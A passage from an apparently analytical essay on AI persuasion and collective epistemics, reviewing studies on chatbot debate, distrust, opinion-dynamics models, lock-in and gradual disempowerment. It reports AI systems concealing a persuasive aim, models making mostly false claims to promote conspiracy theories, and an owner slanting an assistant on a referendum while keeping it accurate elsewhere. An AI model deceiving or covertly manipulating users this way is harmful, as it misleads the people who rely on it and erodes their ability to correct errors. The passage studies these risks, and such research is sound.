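Salvi and colleagues also found that the chatbot's sales pitch was less effective when hidden. When they told the chatbot to conceal its aim, participants correctly identified under 10% of the promotion, but only 41% chose a sponsored book, which is still almost twice the rate for the search page. An assistant's owner might likewise have to accept a weaker effect to avoid detection.

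### When persuaders compete

People who can't check a chatbot's claims may still be able to judge them if a second chatbot argues against them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, one AI adviser argued for a side that the researchers had picked at random. In others, two copies of the same model argued against each other. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with two advisers and fell from 61% to 60% with one. A single adviser talked people with mainstream views out of a correct answer in 23% of sessions, compared with 9% for two advisers.

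*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on little-known scientific and technological subjects. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser did not improve it.

The evidence on two-sided exposure is encouraging, but it comes from evenly matched contests on questions with a correct answer. In each one, the same model argued both sides to the same person, in the same number of turns. None of these conditions is guaranteed in a referendum.

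An invented example shows which inequalities would matter most. Two campaigns in the minimum-wage referendum use chatbots, and the table is based on the assumption that their effects add up across the electorate.

| "Yes" campaign | "No" campaign | Average net shift |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 10% of voters, moves them 10 points | Reaches 10%, moves them 10 points | 0 |
| Reaches 10%, moves them 14 points | Reaches 10%, moves them 10 points | 0.4 points towards yes |
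| Reaches 30%, moves them 10 points | Reaches 10%, moves them 10 points | 2 points towards yes |

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found a difference between AI at full speed and AI slowed to a debater's pace that is about as large as the gap between 14 and 10 points. Tripling an AI's reach increases its total effect five times as much as that advantage in skill does, which again favours the owner of a widely installed assistant. A rival may also never learn which users received the slanted answer, and so be unable to reply to them.

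The zero average shift in the first row can hide a problem. If the two campaigns talk to different people, a fifth of the electorate has heard only one side and moved toward it, half of them in each direction. Their shifts cancel out, but nobody has had the benefit of hearing both sides debate.

Lying does not consistently help a persuader, but it does not reliably make listeners harder to persuade either. In another of the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 82% of the factual claims Grok 4 made in favour of conspiracy theories were false, and it was about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them. Gemini 3 Pro's claims were false even more often, but it was worse at promoting the theories than at debunking them.

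The truthful side did better after the conversation ended. When the researchers told people that the AI had misled them and had another AI rebut its false claims, belief in the conspiracy fell by 19 points in the first experiment, to below its starting level. An honest campaign could seldom expect such good conditions, because this correction was immediate, went unanswered and came with an admission that the first AI had lied.

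Arguments against a conspiracy theory also changed what people said they would share more than arguments for it did. The proportion who said they would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, and rose by no more than 9 points with any model after they heard the case for it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues infer that honest bots might beat dishonest ones where both compete, even if each changes private beliefs equally well. They did not test bots in direct competition, and the posts were mock-ups that nobody published.

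Developers can also limit how well a model promotes false beliefs. When the researchers told an ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell from about 12 points to under 5, while its ability to debunk them barely changed. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations where it was told to promote one. But Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always complied, and a dishonest campaign can choose a model that does. A rule requiring accuracy also leaves room for paltering, or misleading people with true statements, which is probably how the restricted GPT-4o still had some effect.

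### The cost of distrust

*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) treats too much scrutiny and too little as separate errors, and recommends scrutiny in proportion to how unreliable a claim is likely to be. A hypothetical case shows why the proportion matters. An assistant gives 100 answers, 90 true and 10 false, and a user believes 80% of each kind, or 72 true answers and 8 false ones. If a warning makes the user believe half as many of each, they avoid 4 false beliefs but lose 36 true ones. If 90 of the 100 answers were false instead, the same warning would mean they avoid 36 false beliefs and lose 4 true ones.

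DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured this drawback in real conversations. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to persuade them of the view held by most academic economists. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This reduced the correction to their beliefs by 28%. The share who abandoned the misconception completely fell from 34% to 22%.

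The suspicious participants wrote more and argued more, just as people in the UK experiment argued back when they knew the chatbot's aim. Arguing back protected people from a one-sided campaign, but it kept others attached to a mistake. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports a related pattern among 336 participants. People with more extreme views sometimes held them more firmly when a chatbot disagreed, although this finding was exploratory.

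The contrast with *Just the Facts* suggests that a warning's effect depends on what it leads people to suspect. Learning that an AI was meant to change their minds did not stop conspiracy believers from weighing its evidence, but learning that it was aligned with the other party made people harder to correct. The studies covered different topics, so this comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, a politician who dislikes a chatbot's claims about the economy can easily make them less persuasive by calling the chatbot partisan, without answering its arguments.

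Distrust can also spread to evidence that has nothing to do with chatbots. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that people who know about deepfakes can be more sceptical of images from sources they don't recognise. That is a sensible defence against a forged video of a candidate taking a bribe, but it also helps a candidate who did take one and claims that AI made the recording. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a public hardened against AI persuasion would ignore important new discoveries, though they don't estimate how likely this is.

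### Telling honest systems from slanted ones

MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless expect AI to improve people's reasoning overall. AI fact-checkers could quickly add context to misleading posts, as community notes on X already do, and could point out manipulation attempts by other AI systems. Forecasting systems could build public records of how often their predictions came true. Conversations with AI have already reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations left people with no lasting skill at spotting false claims on their own, so the benefit may depend on people returning to the AI.

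Going back to an AI is wise only if it is honest, and users have to be able to tell. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can. In one of its four experiments, students had four conversations with an AI adviser about questions in science, logic and probability. The adviser was right in all four for some students and wrong in all four for others. In a fifth conversation, it argued against the correct answer each student was most confident in. The table shows how often it persuaded students to abandon that answer.

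| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Students learned the right answer each time | Students got no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who got feedback learned to ignore the bad adviser. Students who got no feedback trusted the bad adviser at least as much as the good one, though chance could explain the gap between 38% and 48%. This supports Mercier's claim that people adjust their trust to a source's competence, but only when something outside the conversation reveals that competence. The researchers had told the students not to look anything up, so people who check an assistant's answers elsewhere should do better.

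The students behind the 67% figure had good reason to trust the adviser, given its track record, and that trust made them easier to mislead the one time it was wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that trust an AI earns on questions people can verify will carry over to more controversial ones. A dishonest owner could exploit this by keeping an assistant accurate on recipes, spreadsheets and weather while slanting what it tells users about a referendum.

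MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that customers will prefer honest models and that competition will therefore favour those models. This is plausible for programmers, who find out quickly when code doesn't run, but less so for people asking political questions, who may get feedback years later or never. Participants in the conspiracy experiments, for example, rated the misleading AI's arguments more highly.

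Institutions could supply some of the missing feedback. An electoral commission or a university could audit assistants and publish separate accuracy scores for each subject, so that people would not trust an assistant's answers about tax because of its good record on sport. This would work for questions such as what a ballot measure would legalise, but much less well against paltering, which misleads people with true statements that would pass an accuracy check.

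## From individual shifts to collective loss

A society whose members are easy to persuade can still correct its mistakes if someone notices them and others have to respond. The sixth premise, collective effect, is that AI persuasion takes this ability away. This premise has the least direct evidence of the six. Researchers have modelled the process mathematically, simulated it and found possible early signs of it in what people write, but they have not documented a society losing this ability because of AI.

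### Why an average shift is not enough

Suppose chatbots raise average support for a higher minimum wage from 40 to 50 on a 100-point scale in two countries. In the first, economists later find that the higher minimum wage led to job losses, newspapers report it, and support falls again. In the second, economists rely on the same chatbots as everyone else, and nobody looks for evidence of job losses. A survey experiment would find the same 10-point shift in both countries. Control could also disappear without any shift in opinion, if a government stopped responding to what the public wants.

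Experiments on individuals can even give a wrong estimate of how far a population moves. Researchers usually assume that treating one participant does not affect another's answers, but voters talk to each other. If a chatbot moves 500 people by 10 points, and each of them then moves a friend in the control group by 4, the measured effect falls from 10 points to 6, while the average movement across all 1,000 people rises from 5 to 7. Friends could also talk the first group out of their new opinions. To measure either effect, researchers would have to assign whole towns or networks to the chatbot instead of separate individuals.

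Communication researchers Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object more broadly, in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, that most trials treat persuasion as a change inside one person after exposure to a message. Their field has challenged this stimulus–response model for decades, because a message's effect also depends on who people think is speaking and whose interests they think the speaker serves. In transcripts from Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, Wardle and colleagues found participants who dismissed the chatbot as naive, including one who told it that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". An average shift in belief hides such differences in how people interpret the same system.

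Wardle and colleagues point out that the trials leave out what people do with a claim after the conversation, such as repeating, checking or arguing about it. They were writing about chatbots that debunk falsehoods, and they still value randomised trials for establishing causes. Their criticism does not show that individual shifts add up to a collective loss.

### Shared errors and false consensus

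If most people consult the same few AI systems, people's mistakes are no longer independent, which was enough to make a majority unreliable in the jury-theorem example. Competition between companies helps only if their systems make different mistakes. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* that different systems often make similar mistakes. The researchers told nine models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics without changing the meaning. The models still shifted the posts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism, and models from different families mostly shifted them in the same direction. The researchers suggest this may be because developers train on much the same internet text.

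Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) explain in *Technohybridism* that this differs from ordinary changes in language, in which thousands of people invent new phrases separately and their inventions go in many directions. People who choose from suggestions by the same few models make correlated choices from the start.

Edits like these could also mislead people about what others think. They could create a false consensus as a fleet of AI personas does, but with posts from real people instead of invented ones. Tsirtsis and colleagues give the example of someone who writes that AI "might be a useful tool" in education and accepts a rewrite urging everyone to embrace it. Readers then see an enthusiasm that the writer does not feel. If millions of people accept such rewrites, public opinion of AI will look more favourable than it is. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured how the models changed the posts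 and only simulated the effect on readers, so this mechanism is plausible but has not been observed.

AI can also change how people read each other's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context, and applied it to 78 posts about abortion. Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it, compared with more than half and 4% for pro-life posts. The researchers traced the difference to one of X's four guidelines for Grok, an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives. Without that guideline, the remaining bias was too small to distinguish from chance. The study did not test whether the slanted context changes anyone's mind.

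### A simple opinion model

A small mathematical model shows how a weak influence could accumulate across a population. Each month, everyone adopts a new opinion on the 0–100 scale, made up of 98% of their neighbours' average opinion and 2% of the position of one AI source. If everyone has the same total influence on others, the neighbours' part spreads opinions around without changing the overall mean. The mean therefore follows a simple rule:

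next month's mean = 0.98 × this month's mean + 0.02 × the source's position

The gap between the mean and the source shrinks by 2% a month, so 0.98ⁿ of it remains after *n* months. Half remains after about 34 months (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.98). If the mean starts at 40 and the source stays at 70, the mean rises by only 0.6 points in the first month but reaches 55 in just under three years and 67 in ten.

The 2% weight is invented but not absurd. It moves the mean by about 1.2 points in the first two months, or 0.04 standard deviations if opinions have a standard deviation of 32 points. Kalla's slanted chatbot had a similar effect over eight weeks (0.034 standard deviations), but the result was also compatible with no effect, in which case the weight would be zero and the mean would never move.

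Small changes to the assumptions produce very different outcomes:

| Version of the model | Where a mean of 40 ends up |
|---|---|
| One source fixed at 70 | 70 |
| The same source, but people also give weight 0.1 to their original opinion | 45 |
| Two sources, at 70 and 10, with weight 0.01 each | 40 |
| The same two sources, with weights of 0.015 and 0.005 | 55 |
| One source that copies the current mean | 40, until some event moves it |

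The first result depends on nothing drawing people back to their original opinion. In the second row, people keep returning to that opinion, perhaps because it comes from their own experience of low pay or of running a shop. The source then moves them by 5 points instead of 30, however long it continues. Evidence about the world would have a similar effect if people kept encountering it. A forecast of mass persuasion based on this model therefore has to explain why people would stop consulting their own experience.

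Two opposed sources keep the mean at their midpoint only if people give them equal weight. In the fourth row, the source at 70 has three times the weight of the other, so the mean is halfway between the midpoint and 70.

The mean can also stay steady while the population splits. Suppose half of the population listens only to the source at 70 and the other half only to the source at 10, each with weight 0.02. The mean stays at 40. The two halves settle about 6 points apart if a tenth of each person's neighbours belong to the other half, about 30 points apart if a hundredth do, and 60 points apart if none do. Halving the contact between the two groups widens the gap about as much as doubling the weight of both sources.

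A source that copies public opinion can allow lasting damage even though it pushes nobody. If a hoax lowers support by 5 points, the source copies the new mean and nothing brings support back. A source fixed at the old mean would have reversed half of the drop in 34 months. If random events typically move the mean by a point each month, after ten years it will typically be 11 points from where it began, compared with 5 points with a fixed source.

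Opinion in the model would drift just as far without an AI source. The copying source therefore does damage only if it replaces something that kept opinion from drifting, such as a newspaper that sends reporters to find out what happened.

### What richer models add

Tsirtsis and colleagues analysed a similar model in which AI edits the posts that people see. Each person gives some weight, called stubbornness, to their original opinion. Suppose the AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards its own neutral point. In the simplest version of their model, the population's average opinion eventually shifts 1.9 times as far as a single round of editing moves the average post if stubbornness is 0.3, and 6.6 times as far if it is 0.05. The shift grows because people absorb the edited opinions and write new posts based on them, which the AI then edits too.

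In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom used AI to edit their posts, the long-run shift in opinions was up to 8.9 times the effect of one round. The edits were also real, but the simulations assumed a rule for how people change their minds and had users accept every edit.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, modeled an AI that learns from people's current beliefs and reports a summary back to them. People in the model's majority and minority mostly talk within their own group, so the majority's views already count for too much. An AI that updates quickly absorbs this distortion and returns it to everyone. Developers could try to correct for it by giving the minority more weight in the training data. If the AI updates slowly, some choices of weights improve on having no AI across the whole range of societies studied,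 but if it updates quickly, essentially none do.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, separate AI systems, each trained on people with first-hand knowledge of one topic, improved learning on every topic. Replacing them with a single global system made learning worse on at least one. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people receive no new evidence after the start, so their model shows how AI redistributes existing knowledge, but not how quickly a society would notice that events had proved its beliefs wrong.

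### The lock-in hypothesis

A user tells an assistant that crime is rising. The developer trains the next version on conversations like this one, and the new version is slightly more confident that crime is rising. The user takes the new version's answer as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects what the user said earlier. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that such double counting could leave a whole population confident in a false belief that new evidence can barely change.

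In their mathematical model, people keep gathering evidence about some quantity and also consult one AI, which learns from all of them. The outcome depends on the product of the number of users, the trust the AI places in each user, and the trust each user places in the AI. Everyone eventually reaches the truth if this product is at most 1, but they settle on a false answer if it is higher. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to produce a false answer, where trust of 1 means treating the other's opinion as equally reliable as one's own.

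The threshold exists because evidence accumulates at a steady rate, while the confidence from double counting compounds. Above the threshold, people soon become so confident that another year of evidence makes almost no difference. In the simpler model, the source that copied public opinion left people unanchored but still open to new information, whereas in Qiu and colleagues' model they become too confident to respond to it.

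A country with millions of users would not automatically cross the threshold, because people tend to trust each member of a large group less than they trust a friend. The model also assumes that users don't realise the AI has been learning from them. If they did, they could discount its answers. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking and information the AI obtains independently of its users could also prevent lock-in.

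They then simulated the process with 100 AI agents as members of the public and another as an expert authority that summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the agents converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, and other simulations suggest that the result can depend on which AI model is used. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), agents running on Meta's Llama drifted towards agreement in most networks, while those running on Google's Gemma stayed evenly split between two extremes throughout. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agents typically reached consensus across 764 experiments, but adds that researchers have rarely tested such models on real social groups. Agreement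 among the agents is therefore weak evidence about how real people's opinions would change.

### Are people's opinions and language converging?

Qiu and colleagues also looked for lock-in among real users. They analysed about 838,000 conversations from a website that gave the public access to ChatGPT for a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards each time the site switched to a newer version of a model, which fits a feedback loop.

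Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and do not know why the drops occurred. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also a poor guide to what they believe. For example, if users began asking GPT-4 mainly for help with programming, they would mention fewer political ideas without changing their opinions.

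In a controlled study for *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use an AI model. The participants who let it write much of their text were nearly 70% more likely to take a neutral position. But they chose how much to rely on it, and people with no strong opinion may be more willing to let a machine write for them.

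A second test avoided this problem. The researchers had three companies' models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students' changes were small and varied, while the models' were large and moved the essays in a common direction. Even when asked to correct grammar, a model could alter the argument. One student had written that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, and a model reversed this to say the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

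There is stronger evidence that people's style is converging than that their opinions are. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that AI made writing more uniform while its core content stayed the same. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an estimate that AI helped write about 14% of the text of United Nations press releases by late 2024. They also cite a study in which words typical of chatbots became more common in unscripted speech after ChatGPT's release. These findings don't show that people's opinions have converged, since two politicians can use the same phrases to defend opposite policies.

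How far even style converges depends on how people use the technology. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, show mathematically that a shared assistant makes everyone write the same way only if they give up their own preferences. If they keep some of those preferences, differences shrink but survive, and assistants that adapt to each writer can preserve more of them. For beliefs, though, Qiu and colleagues point out that a personalised assistant could replace one echo chamber for everybody with a separate one for each user.

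### Institutions that no longer need the public

The dangers described so far arise when people fail to notice a mistake. People could also notice a mistake and agree about it, but find that nothing changes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation. American workers, for instance, have received about 60% of national income for over a century. A government that misled its citizens badly enough would eventually lose the economists, soldiers and taxpayers it relied on.

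AI could remove that dependence by doing the work more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments tend to answer less to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Elections might continue while politicians asked AI which laws to pass and how to write them. If the public found an error in those laws, it would have little leverage to get it fixed. Persuasion could speed this up by making people less likely to organise, but the argument doesn't depend on AI changing anyone's opinions.

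The argument rests mainly on incentives and historical comparison. The closest data comes from scientific peer review, one of the institutions that detect errors. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for a large AI conference in 2026. According to an earlier analysis, AI had written or heavily edited 21% of them. The AI-written or heavily edited reviews gave scores a point higher on average and focused less on whether the research was clear or important. Reviewers who used AI may already have been more hurried or lenient, so the comparison does not prove that AI raised the scores. Marchal and colleagues fear a later stage, in which AI produces so much research that human review becomes obsolete.

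Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. In their account every feedback loop makes matters worse, but people also organise, refuse to cooperate and change their minds about a technology. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. This objection is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or inevitable. It is less reassuring about the outcome, because Jedlička expects that the fight over AI could itself be severely disruptive.

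### Societies have absorbed new media before

The strongest objection to the premise of collective effect is that societies have adapted to new media before. Print, radio, television and social media each gave a few people new power over what many others believed, and each made observers fear for the public's ability to reason. Societies responded with libel laws, professional journalism, broadcasting rules and fact-checkers. A critic can reasonably ask why AI should be the first medium to which societies fail to adapt, especially when the evidence of harm so far consists mostly of simulations and changes in writing style.

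Part of the reply is that saying societies "absorbed" earlier media overlooks the serious harm done along the way. The Nazi government promoted cheap radio sets to spread its propaganda, and Germans regained a free press only after other countries had defeated that government. It is also unclear whether societies have absorbed social media yet. Qiu and colleagues note that systematic reviews have not settled whether its recommendations trap people in echo chambers.

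Kulveit and colleagues reply differently, arguing that earlier media carried ideas, but people still had to create, spread and believe them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI can write, recommend and discuss ideas without human help, so a harmful idea could keep circulating after the people it harmed had abandoned it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, people would not think ten times faster, and many institutions would keep their old schedules. They compare this to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Libel law and professional journalism took generations to develop, and a society in that position would not have that long to develop their equivalents.

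Both replies are about what AI may become. Today's chatbots resemble earlier media in that they still depend on human reporters, researchers and readers, so the historical objection is strong against predictions of an imminent collapse. It would be much weaker if AI took over the work of finding and correcting errors, because societies absorbed earlier media through that work.

### Measurable signs of loss

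If the decline would be gradual, researchers need measurements that could detect it early. Liapis and Panagopoulos stress that these measurements need a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Newspapers were closing before chatbots existed, for example, so a fall in their number does not by itself show that AI is doing harm.

The effective number of sources, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares, measures source diversity better than a simple count because it accounts for how unevenly people use the sources. If one assistant has 70% of users and nine others divide the rest equally, the effective number is about 2, not 10. If all nine run on the leader's model, it is 1. Researchers should also check whether different models make the same mistakes by asking them questions with known answers. Falling variety in public opinion is a more ambiguous sign,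 because opinions also converge when everyone learns the truth.

One way to measure collective control is to track how long a society takes to correct a false belief. After a scientific journal retracts a prominent finding or a statistical office revises an important figure, researchers could measure how long it takes for half of those who believed the original to give it up. They could separately measure how long AI assistants and government documents keep repeating it. If corrections that used to take six months began to take 18, the society would be losing control even if most of its beliefs were still accurate. Because some errors are much harder to explain than others, researchers would need many cases, ideally from places that adopted AI at different times.

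Outages let researchers observe whether people can manage without a single AI provider, which market share does not measure. If a popular assistant goes offline for a day, researchers can see whether newsrooms still check claims and whether courts and ministries still produce reasoned decisions. Governments could also run planned drills in which officials reproduce a sample of recent decisions without the usual system. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and public bodies could publish the same figure for their own.

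These measurements are more informative together. A country with few sources but quick corrections may just have efficient sources. But if corrections also slow down and officials cannot work without their main provider, the country would have trouble discovering that the provider was wrong.
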